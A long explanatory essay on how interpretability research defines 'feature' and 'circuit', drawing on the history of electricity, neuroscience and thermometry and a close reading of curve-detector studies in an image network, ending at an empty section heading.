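# How interpretability research fixes the meaning of terms such as feature and circuit

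## What features and circuits are, and why their meaning is unsettled

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains how a neural network behaves by examining the computations inside it. The people who build a network set up its training but don't choose what it learns, and the result is a large set of numbers with no description of what they do. Researchers use two main terms for the structure they find there, feature and circuit. A feature is a unit of what the network represents, such as a curve in a photograph. A circuit is a part of the network's computation, drawn as nodes and connections, to which researchers attribute a given behaviour. Both terms took on their present role in work on image networks that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2020. Most papers in the field now use them, but their meaning still varies from paper to paper.

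### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in steps called layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results, and usually passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training determines the weights. The numbers the neurons compute, called activations, vary with the input.

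A layer with two neurons produces two activations, which mark a point on a plane. One photograph might give the point (3, 4) and another (4, −3). A direction in this plane is an arrow of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8). We measure how far a point lies along the arrow by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. This gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the first photograph and 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 for the second. The photographs differ by 5 along this direction, but only by 1 in the first neuron's activation. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so their activation space has thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

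Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both read the stream and add their results back to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

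stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

so that the stream at any depth equals the original input plus everything that earlier components have written. Because the contributions add up, researchers can ask what each component supplied. The layout also explains why they turned from neurons to directions. Inside an MLP the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status. Nothing in the residual stream singles out its coordinates in this way, and a meaningful quantity there has no reason to line up with one of them.

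### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out what an activation does, researchers change it and watch the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) introduced a toy network small enough to show this by hand. It sends a number x to three hidden units, H1, H2 and H3, with weights 1, 0 and 1, then adds up the units with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x, so the network copies its input.

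Ablation removes a value. On the input 5, the hidden units hold (5, 0, 5). Setting H3 to zero drops the output from 5 to 0, whereas setting H1 to zero changes nothing. Patching replaces a value with the one from another input. On the input 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1), and replacing H3's value with its value of 5 from the first input changes the output to 5. Steering pushes the activations along a direction. Adding 1 to H2 on the input 1 raises the output from 1 to 3. This result is a little odd, since H2 is zero on every input the network can receive.

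### Rival uses of the two words

In a review of the field's causal claims, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four things that researchers in this field call a feature:

- A single neuron, such as H3 in the toy network. Early work used the word this way, until polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, made it hard to maintain.
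- A linear direction in activation space, like the arrow (0.6, 0.8) above, along which activations vary with some property of interest.
- A latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Joshi and colleagues consider this the dominant current usage.
- A node in a circuit, meaning a unit with a causal part in some behaviour.

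All of these are items inside the model that a researcher can intervene on. The list omits a use found in many papers, where "feature" means a property of the input, such as being a curve or expressing praise.

Recent papers still define "feature" in different ways. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the sparse-autoencoder sense. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses the word for the human-interpretable properties that activations encode, rather than for their encoding. For their own argument, Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace (a line, a plane or a larger flat region through the origin) and treat whether a given subspace means anything as an experimental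 question.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. They define a feature associated with a concept as "a geometric structure in the model's activation space" whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. A randomly chosen direction would almost certainly fail this definition, though it counts as a feature for Joshi and colleagues. Barez and colleagues deliberately leave the mathematical form open, so the structure may be a line or a curved surface, and they treat existing methods for finding it as approximations. They also caution that although researchers have found a direction that pushes language models towards or away from refusing a request, it may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

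The survey is not quite consistent about whether a network can have a feature that nobody could describe. Its definition of a concept allows for units of information that no human could name, but within the same two pages, the passage leading up to its definition of a feature reserves the word "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts.

Barez and colleagues represent the whole computation as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part feeds another. They define a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to a behaviour. In the toy network, it would be the path from the input through H3 to the output. Two lines of research use this definition. One looks for the smallest set of components, such as attention heads, that reproduces the model's performance on a dataset of examples of some capability. The other traces how features combine to produce the model's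 decision on one particular input. A circuit for a thousand sentences and a circuit for a single sentence therefore explain different things, even when they share components. Since the nodes may themselves be features, anything unclear about the term "feature" also makes "circuit" unclear.

### Vehicle and content

In the post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, traced part of the confusion to a single equivocation. He borrowed a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, which is the item inside the system that does the representing, and its content, which is the thing outside that it stands for. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

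Williams collected sentences in which the meaning of "feature" shifts between a vehicle, which is a part of the network, and a content, which is what that part represents. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which is true only of vehicles. In the same paper they describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and a dog's head is a content. In a 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for contents, such as "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", but they also count curve detectors, which are parts of a network, as features.

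Using "feature" for both a content and its vehicle, the direction that represents it, can obscure what a claim means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* defines features as directions, then introduces superposition as the hypothesis that "networks represent more features than they have neurons". If features are directions, it is hard to see what this hypothesis rules out, because even a plane contains infinitely many directions. If features are contents, the hypothesis is that a network represents more contents than it has neurons by using overlapping directions as vehicles, which could turn out to be false.

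Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate two research questions that the single word "feature" makes look like one. One is about content, such as whether an image model represents dogs or merely fluffy things, and the other is about vehicles, such as whether it does so with single neurons or with directions. An experiment may answer the question about vehicles while leaving the content open.

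Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why correlation is not enough to establish what a state represents. Suppose a state occurs whenever a dog is in view. It also occurs whenever the eye receives the pattern of light that a dog reflects, and in bad light a horse sets it off. The correlation alone gives no reason to prefer the interpretation that the state represents dogs and was incorrect for the horse over the interpretation that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and was correct both times. One influential reply is that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for and the success that this use brings. Philosophers first grounded such functions in evolution, but in Nicholas Shea's version, which Landau and Keren favour for AI, learning can supply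 them too. This gives researchers studying a neural network a reason to intervene on a value and see what later layers do with it.

### The same numbers, two verdicts

Interventions also leave room for disagreement, as the toy network shows. A researcher can patch only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction, rather than a whole neuron. Let the direction be v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mixture of H1 and H2 that leaves out H3. The inputs 1 and 5 give the hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). These differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding that part to the first state gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

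Makelov and colleagues regard the result as an illusion, in which v only appears to be a feature that carries the value of x. The unit that carries the signal is H3. The output doesn't depend on H1, and H2 is zero on every input, so neither plays a part in how the network normally works. The patch turns a difference in H1 into activity in H2, which does affect the output, and so activates a "dormant parallel pathway".

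Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such cases occur, and expect them to be common, but reject the label "illusion". They call these cases "simply facts about how networks work". The activations that real inputs produce will usually vary partly in directions that the next layer ignores, and a good representation need not avoid those directions. Wu and colleagues also object to the critics' test, which removes from a direction whatever the next layer ignores and then patches along the remainder. If the effect shrinks a great deal, the critics suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues show that H3, which the critics treat as the obviously genuine case, fails this test. What remains of H3's direction (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, not to 5.

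This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it depends on a convention. The remainder is shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues report that the original implementation stretches it back to length 1, which they expect to make matters worse for H3. With the stretched direction, their patching formula gives an output of 5, with no loss. But the same stretching also gives 5 for v, so the test then cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

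The two groups dispute some measurements on the language model GPT-2. In the toy network, every weight and every possible activation is known, and both sides accept them. The definition by Barez and colleagues does not settle their disagreement either. The value along v is always x/√2, so it predicts the input perfectly, and changing it changes the output as a change in x would. Ablation along v also brings the output down to 0, just as ablating H3 does. The objection to v is that the network still copies its input when H1 and H2 are both set to zero. Whether this disqualifies v depends on whether a feature must lie on the path that the network ordinarily uses. Makelov and colleagues require that, but someone who only wants to control the output may not care.

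In other cases, new measurements do shift the argument. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) extended the word "feature" to structures of several dimensions. One example was the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle and use for sums such as "two days after Monday". The paper reported that the circle represents time continuously, with the early hours of a day lying towards the previous day and the late hours towards the next.

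Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the circle of weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, to test whether positions between the days mean anything. They again found the shift with clock time, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. A phrase unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. When they steered a weekday's activation part of the way towards the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train hardly changed, whereas an equally large push out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Equal steps around the circle at an early layer had little effect near each day and a large effect in between. Steering at a late layer gave a smoother response, so the result depends somewhat on the layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate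 states arranged in a circle than like one continuous ring.

That is progress on what the space between the days encodes, since it seems to rule out the time of day. It does not establish whether the model has one circular feature or seven features that lie on a circle. The answer depends on what counts as a single feature, and researchers disagree about this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as how best to carve a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of joints. In biology, organs and cells are both legitimate parts of an animal, and the choice between them depends on what one is trying to explain. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by the understanding, prediction and control it allows in a given context. On that view, v might be a feature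 for an engineer who wants to change the output but not for a scientist who wants to know how the network copies. If a network does have one true set of joints, better instruments should eventually find them, and researchers can then base the definition on them. Researchers had to start using the terms before they knew whether such joints exist, and they still do not know.

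## How exploratory experiments formed concepts in electricity and neuroscience

Scientists in older fields have also had to use terms before they knew what, if anything, those terms named. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the historian of science Friedrich Steinle calls such situations formative periods and argues that experiments serve a different purpose in them. To test a hypothesis, researchers need reliable language for stating it, planning the experiment and judging the result. When a new effect doesn't fit their existing language, they can't do this yet, so they vary the conditions, look for regularities and try out concepts for describing those regularities. Steinle calls this exploratory experimentation.

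His main case begins in 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a compass needle. Other researchers easily repeated the experiment but could hardly describe the result, because "attraction" and "repulsion" did not seem to fit the needle's motion. The apparatus was just a battery, a wire and a needle, yet in early reports researchers often needed half a page to describe how the parts were arranged, and each description covered only one experiment.

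Steinle separates concepts from theories. Sorting effects into electric and magnetic ones by how they behave is work on concepts, whereas proposing a hidden substance that produces them is theory. Exploratory experiments lack a theory of the particular effect under study, but Steinle does not claim that they are free of all theory. Mättig (2022), in *Classifying exploratory experimentation*, reports general agreement that they are not, and adds that Steinle clarified his view after many readers took an early paper of his to claim that they were.

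### Du Fay's two electricities

Charles Du Fay, a member of the Academy of Sciences in Paris, worked on electricity in the early 1730s. His contemporaries understood it as a single property, which a rubbed body had if it attracted small, light objects. They listed which materials could acquire it and which could not. Some people had also seen electrified bodies repel things, but the effect was hard to reproduce, and sceptics explained it as attraction by other bodies nearby.

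Du Fay changed one circumstance after another in his experiments. The English experimenter Stephen Gray had written that attraction depends on colour. *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay*, dated December 1733, describes how Du Fay tested this by hanging up nine silk ribbons, one white, one black and seven in the colours of the spectrum, and bringing an electrified glass tube near them. The tube attracted the black ribbon first and the red one last, which seemed to support Gray's claim. After he warmed the ribbons, however, the tube no longer attracted the black and white ones before the others, and after he wetted them it attracted all of them equally. Casting coloured light from a prism onto white gauze also made no difference to the attraction. He concluded that the differences came from the dyes rather than the colours. He also revised the lists of electric and non-electric materials. By heating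 bodies more thoroughly than others had, he showed that one after another could be electrified by rubbing, until the only exceptions were metals and soft or fluid substances.

The old vocabulary, in which a body was either electric or not, was good enough to describe these results. He had more trouble with repulsion. He first showed that it was real by changing the surroundings and by keeping a scrap of gold leaf hovering above the tube. Then he varied how he electrified the bodies and how strongly, their size and material, what they rested on, the distance between them, and the presence of a third body. Most of the results remained confusing, but he found one regularity. An electrified body attracts a body that is not electrified, passes electricity to it when the two touch or come close, and then repels it. This explained why gold leaf jumps to the tube, then away from it, and returns once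 it has touched something else and lost its electricity.

Du Fay expected from this rule that any two electrified bodies would repel each other. Two gold leaves floated by the same glass tube did repel each other. But when he held a rubbed piece of copal, a hard resin, near a leaf hovering above the tube, the leaf flew to the copal and stuck to it. He suspected that he had held out an unrubbed part of the copal, so he repeated the trial many times, but the result stayed the same. Amber and sealing wax also attracted the leaf, while rock crystal and a second glass tube repelled it.

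The old vocabulary had no terms for the pattern in these trials. The leaf, the glass and the copal were all "electrified", but some electrified bodies repelled each other and others attracted each other. Du Fay proposed that there are two electricities, which he called vitreous, after glass, and resinous, after substances like copal. Bodies with the same electricity repel each other, and bodies with different ones attract. The leaf had taken its electricity from glass, so glass repelled it and copal attracted it. His earlier rule became a special case of the new one.

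Du Fay also supplied a test for telling the two kinds of electricity apart. Silk takes on resinous electricity, so one electrifies a silk thread and holds the unknown body, also electrified, near it. If the two attract each other, the body is vitreous, and if they repel, it is resinous. This comes close to an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure used to detect what it names. Du Fay noted that the test misleads when one of the bodies is only weakly electrified, because the other will then attract it whatever its kind.

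Steinle presents the episode as concept formation rather than hypothesis testing. Du Fay's account complicates this a little, because he wrote that he had a hypothesis and that the copal contradicted it. But a test could only have shown that his rule was wrong. To state a better rule, he needed a distinction that neither the old rule nor the vocabulary of the time contained.

Later experimenters found that the kind of electricity a body acquires can change with the material it is rubbed with, so that even glass can acquire either kind. Du Fay had believed that the body's own material alone determines the kind. He had checked this by rubbing silk, wool and feathers both with his hands and with silk, and the kind never changed. Benjamin Franklin's terms "positive" and "negative" replaced "vitreous" and "resinous". Franklin explained the two states as a surplus and a lack of a single fluid,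 while others assumed two fluids. That dispute was still open in the nineteenth century, but both sides accepted that there were two states.

Textbooks of 1739 and 1744 already presented the two electricities as fact, and Steinle takes the lack of debate as a sign that Du Fay had offered a way of speaking rather than a theory. But the reception was less smooth than this suggests. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell thought the discovery had received too little attention. He noted that Franklin and his friends in Philadelphia found the same two states in 1747 and believed they were unknown in Europe. According to *Sparks and Lightning*, an encyclopedia article, the most prominent French electrician of the time, Jean-Antoine Nollet, kept the two electricities but thought they differed in the strength and direction of a flow, not in kind. The rediscovery in Philadelphia is arguably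 better evidence for the distinction than the textbooks are, though it was not fully independent, since Franklin's group had apparatus and information from England.

### Bug detectors and the brain's default mode

Du Fay worked mostly with instruments that others had introduced, but researchers in neuroscience often have to build the instrument and form the concept together. The philosopher Philipp Haueis (2022), in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience*, divides this process into three steps. Researchers first define a term by the conditions of an experiment. Next, they compare those conditions with the world outside the laboratory to judge whether the term matters there. Finally, they use their tools to tie the term, tentatively, to a particular entity or activity.

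His first case is a study of the frog's optic nerve that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959. Earlier researchers had probed frog vision with small spots of light, which makes sense if visual neurons respond to changes of brightness point by point. Lettvin's group doubted that they do, and showed the frog as many kinds of things as they could, including a dull black disc that they moved with a magnet. They recorded from single nerve fibres with microelectrodes while varying the size, shape, speed and path of the objects and the overall lighting. They distinguished four types of fibre, one of which responded to convex objects and kept firing as long as the object stayed in the fibre's part of the visual field. Shapes that were not convex produced no response, whereas changing an object's size only modified the response. They called these fibres convexity detectors.

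In the second step, the group moved a fly-sized object in front of a photograph of a frog's habitat, and the fibres responded strongly. When they moved the photograph instead, the fibres did not respond. The group inferred that these fibres help the frog catch prey, and "convexity detector" became "bug detector". The third step depended on two tools, platinum-coated microelectrodes that the group developed and an electron microscope. Humberto Maturana, a member of the group, used the microscope to show that earlier counts of the nerve's fibres were too low by a factor of 30. He also found small fibres of a kind that nobody had reported, and the new term referred to these.

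The trials with different shapes directly support the name "convexity detector". The name "bug detector" also implies something about what the signal is for, and Haueis supports this with the photograph test and later research into how frogs and toads catch prey. In the terms that Williams applied to neural networks, the experimenters had identified the vehicle quite precisely but still needed an argument for its content.

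His second case comes from brain imaging. In the 1990s researchers noticed that some areas of the brain were less active during tasks than at rest, and they needed a baseline to interpret the drop. In 2001 Marcus Raichle and colleagues proposed one based on the oxygen extraction fraction, the share of arterial oxygen that an area uses. They divided each area's fraction by the average for the whole brain. Using positron emission tomography (PET), they found ratios close to 1 throughout the brain in people lying awake with their eyes closed, so each area used about the average share. They called this balance between blood flow and oxygen use the default mode of brain function. In diseases of the brain's blood vessels the fraction departs strongly from this uniform pattern, which suggested that a healthy brain maintains the balance outside the scanner too. But PET was not precise enough to show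 the cells that control the width of the vessels, so the group could not tie the term to a mechanism.

Two years later a second group used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to describe a "default mode network", a set of areas whose activity slowly rises and falls together. The older definition of "default mode" does not distinguish this network from the rest of the brain, because the oxygen ratio is about the same everywhere.

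Haueis judges such terms by two norms. A term should identify an "anchoring cause", which means an activity, input or output that is characteristic of the whole mechanism under study. It should also be open-ended, so that researchers can apply it outside the experiment in which it arose and adapt it to new details. His verdicts on the three terms differ:

| Term | Identifies an anchoring cause? | Open-ended? |
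|---|---|---|
| Bug detector | Yes | Yes, it grew into the general concept of a feature detector |
| Default mode | Partly | Not so far |
| Default mode network | No | Yes |

Researchers detect the default mode network (last row) in studies of mind-wandering, autobiographical memory, Alzheimer's disease and depression, and it has influenced theories of how the brain processes information. Yet they have not agreed on a function that would explain why it appears in all these contexts. A term can evidently organise a field without identifying a cause. The weakness of the first norm is that it works best in hindsight. For example, the research on prey-catching that Haueis cites in favour of the bug detector dates from 1987, 28 years after the original experiment.

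### Provisional definitions and imperfect thermometers

The philosopher Uljana Feest (2010), in *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, suggests treating concepts as research tools for studying objects about which people still know little. An operational definition, which defines a term by a procedure, is then a starting point. If the procedure were the term's whole meaning, a different test would define a different concept, and no result could show that a definition was poor. Feest gives an example in an interview, Sutton's *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart* (2025): psychologists first identified implicit memory as the kind of memory that priming tests reveal. In such a test, people who have recently read a word may complete a fragment of it more easily, even if they don't recall reading it. Psychologists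 can use this definition to decide what to measure next, without assuming that other tests reveal the same kind of memory or that there is a single kind to find. According to a summary by New Books Network, Feest's 2025 book, *Operationism in Psychology*, deals with research in which it is unclear what the target is like or whether it exists.

A tool of this kind needs improving, but there is often nothing better to check it against. The standard example is the thermometer, from Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Testing whether mercury expands evenly as it warms would require comparing its expansion with the true temperature. But measuring the true temperature requires a thermometer, and the test is meant to establish whether thermometers are reliable.

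Chang calls the solution epistemic iteration. As Haueis summarises it, each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one, and can correct it, to better serve the researchers' aims. People first relied on the sensation of hot and cold, and they trusted a liquid in a tube because it rose in things that felt warmer. They could then use the liquid to correct the sensation. The same bowl of lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the liquid stands at one height. Experimenters also used the tube to find that water boils at nearly the same point each time, which gave them a fixed mark and, with a second one, a numerical scale.

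Scientists still had to choose which liquid to use. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Regnault could therefore reject the mercury thermometer as a standard at high temperatures. The agreement among air thermometers gave him a reason to build on them instead, though it did not prove them right, since all instruments of one type can share an error.

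### Four questions for a new term

The following four questions are this report's own summary of what these accounts have in common. They apply as easily to "curve detector" or "circuit" as to "vitreous electricity".

1. Can a second, independent procedure pick out the same thing? Lettvin's group recorded signals with electrodes, and the electron microscope separately showed small fibres that could carry them. Du Fay's silk thread is a weaker check, because it relies on the same attractions and repulsions that define the two electricities.
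2. Does the term survive a change of instrument or setting? "Default mode" has had difficulty here, since its definition depends on PET and does not carry over directly to fMRI.
3. Does it support regularities that researchers did not use to define it? Du Fay found that an ivory ball electrified by a glass tube repels whatever the tube repels, and that one electrified by a resin behaves like the resin. The rule for attraction and repulsion does not by itself say that electricity keeps its kind when it passes to another body.
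4. When it fails, do researchers revise it for stated reasons? Horace Barlow had written of "fly detectors" in the frog in 1953 and identified them with cells that respond when a light goes on or off. Lettvin's experiments gave a reason to change that description, because the fibres they found did not need a change in light intensity to respond.

### Stable terms that name nothing

The main objection is that a term can do well on questions like these even if the thing it names does not exist. In the late eighteenth century, for example, many chemists and physicists thought heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Antoine Lavoisier listed it among the elements in 1789. He and Pierre-Simon Laplace had measured the caloric a body gave off by how much ice it melted, and others measured it by how much it warmed water. Laplace also used caloric to explain why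 sound travels faster than Isaac Newton had calculated. He argued that compressing air releases caloric, which warms the air, and this correction brought the calculated speed much closer to the measured one. The term therefore had two measurement procedures, worked for many materials and supported a result that had no part in its definition. But no such fluid exists, and by the middle of the nineteenth century physicists were replacing the caloric theory with the view that heat is a form of energy.

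Steinle can reply by distinguishing concepts from theories. The quantity of heat, as measured by melted ice, remained in use after caloric was abandoned, just as the two electrical states did after the dispute over fluids. In his view, concepts that order phenomena can prove useful or fail to, but they cannot be true or false. This distinction preserves much of the science, but people at the time could not easily have drawn it correctly. Caloric theorists assumed that the total quantity of heat stays the same. This assumption looked like part of the measured concept, but it also turned out to be false. *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* concedes that the boundary between concepts and theories is sometimes impossible to draw.

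Haueis has a more direct answer, because he never treats wide use as sufficient. Caloric could count as open-ended and still fail to identify an anchoring cause, as he says of the default mode network. Feest can accept the example outright. If a concept is a tool for investigating something whose existence is in doubt, using it may show that the thing doesn't exist. In Chang's account of iteration, later stages can correct the first picture, which need not survive. The thermometers used to study caloric remained useful after scientists abandoned the concept.

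None of these replies shows that stability proves existence, and Steinle's main case shows that stability does not select a single vocabulary either. Within about a year and a half of Ørsted's discovery, André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday had developed incompatible concepts from it. Ampère described forces acting at a distance between tiny elements of current, while Faraday developed an account in which lines of force fill the space around wires and magnets. Ampère's version spread widely, but most of the contemporaries who knew of Faraday's found it nearly unintelligible until James Clerk Maxwell began to put it into mathematical form in the late 1850s. Counting users in 1850 would therefore have favoured Ampère, even though Faraday's lines of force became the basis of field theory.

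## Curve detectors in an image network

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a vocabulary for interpretability in *Zoom In*. They compared the field to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic sciences, in which researchers don't agree on what they are studying or how to judge the results. They quoted the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." Some researchers wanted to borrow benchmarks from machine learning, and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about its small parts that experiments could refute. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

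### Three claims about networks

Their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. It is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and so can respond to a pattern wherever it appears. *Zoom In* makes three claims about such networks:

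1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activation space.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative. They modeled them on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong.

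The essay's glossary is looser than its first claim. It defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", so anything that yields one number per image qualifies, including a neuron that nobody can describe. A "meaningful feature" is one that responds to a property people can put into words, such as the presence of a curve. The testable claim is therefore that a network's features are typically meaningful. The glossary defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the network's own weights between adjacent layers. Unlike the definition by Barez and colleagues, this one does not require the circuit to produce a particular behaviour.

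Curve detectors were the main test case. They lie between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and detectors for ears or faces, which many doubt. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of them in a layer called mixed3b, or 3b, which took months instead of the week they had expected. Each neuron responds most to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels at its own orientation.

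### Images made to excite a neuron

The first line of evidence comes from feature visualisation, which constructs an image that excites a chosen neuron:

1. Start with an image of random noise and compute the neuron's activation.
2. For every pixel, calculate whether a small change in brightness or colour would raise or lower that activation.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise it.
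4. Repeat, often thousands of times.

For a neuron that computed 2 × left pixel − right pixel, the procedure would brighten the left pixel and darken the right one.

In a real network, this basic version fills the image with noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes three kinds of remedy. Researchers can penalise fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at each step, though this also suppresses real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after the change keep getting stronger. Or they can use a second model that has learned what natural images look like. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which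 parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

For the neurons in 3b, the result was always a curve, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewards differences between images in a batch. The method helps separate causes from correlates because everything in the image is there to raise the activation. However, it only covers extreme activations, and a neuron that responds most strongly to curves could still respond weakly to something unrelated.

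### Photographs and drawn curves

To see how a neuron behaves on ordinary input, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used photographs, concentrating on one neuron, 3b:379, which fires (has an activation above zero) in 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves close to the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images without a curve. The groups separated well. Strong activations went with curves and weaker ones with imperfect curves, while curves at the wrong orientation produced the most negative values.

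Strong activations are rare, and most of the images that count as curves seem to fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. *Curve Detectors* attributes this partly to labelling errors and partly to how rare clear curves are. To estimate which activations matter to the rest of the network, the paper multiplies each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The paper treats this figure as consistent with a curve detector and attributes the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images.

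Photographs also contain things that occur alongside curves. Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks, so the neuron might be a clock detector. The team could partly check this by multiplying the activation of each neuron in the layer below by its weight to get that neuron's contribution. An image optimised using these contributions showed curves.

Drawn curves are a more direct test, since the experimenter can vary one property and keep the others fixed. The team varied orientation and radius, much as Lettvin's group had varied the shapes they moved in front of a frog. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The colour of a shape and whether it was filled in made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner. But straight edges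 within a narrow range of orientations also produced some response. Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors fragile because barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. They also acknowledge that they could not draw every possible shape.

To test whether the ten neurons belong together, the team rotated a photograph that excited one of them. As it turned, that neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron for the next orientation rose. This is good evidence that the neurons detect the same thing at different orientations, but the test alone cannot show that the thing is a curve, because the whole photograph turns. The neurons also cover the full 360 degrees less completely than *Zoom In* suggested when it described the detectors as tiling that range. In *Curve Detectors*, the plot of responses to drawn curves has two large gaps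 and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two different orientations help fill these gaps.

### Weights, later neurons and a hand-made copy

The remaining arguments concern the circuit. Layer 3b receives input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before it. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one per position, connects each of these detectors to each neuron in 3b. When two connected neurons have similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, so the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights. The pattern of weights rotates from one member of the family to the next.

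The weights show a mechanism for detecting curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in them of a second, unrelated trigger, which makes one less likely. But this reading leaves many small weights unexplained, and it merges two successive sets of weights into one, ignoring the nonlinear step between them.

In the next layer, detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the output of the curve detectors. Landau and Keren favour the view that what a state represents depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. On that view, these later uses bear on what the curve detectors represent. The argument depends on the later neurons being labelled correctly. One neuron in that layer, 4a:406, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata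 and colleagues say it is a judgement call whether to label such a neuron a curve detector or an object detector.

For the last argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a small network and set its weights by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations roughly as InceptionV1's curve detectors do, so the small weights that the account leaves unexplained are not needed for roughly this response. However, the copy lacks the original neurons' tolerance of colour and texture, and it shows only that the algorithm can produce the response, which is weaker than showing that InceptionV1 uses it.

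Other circuits may depend more on the features researchers leave out. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested this in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP did about as badly with only the proposed circuit as it did with only a random circuit of the same size. Combining the random circuit with the features outside the proposed circuit did not help either, so the proposed circuit was necessary for the model's performance but not sufficient.

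### Can the images test intelligibility?

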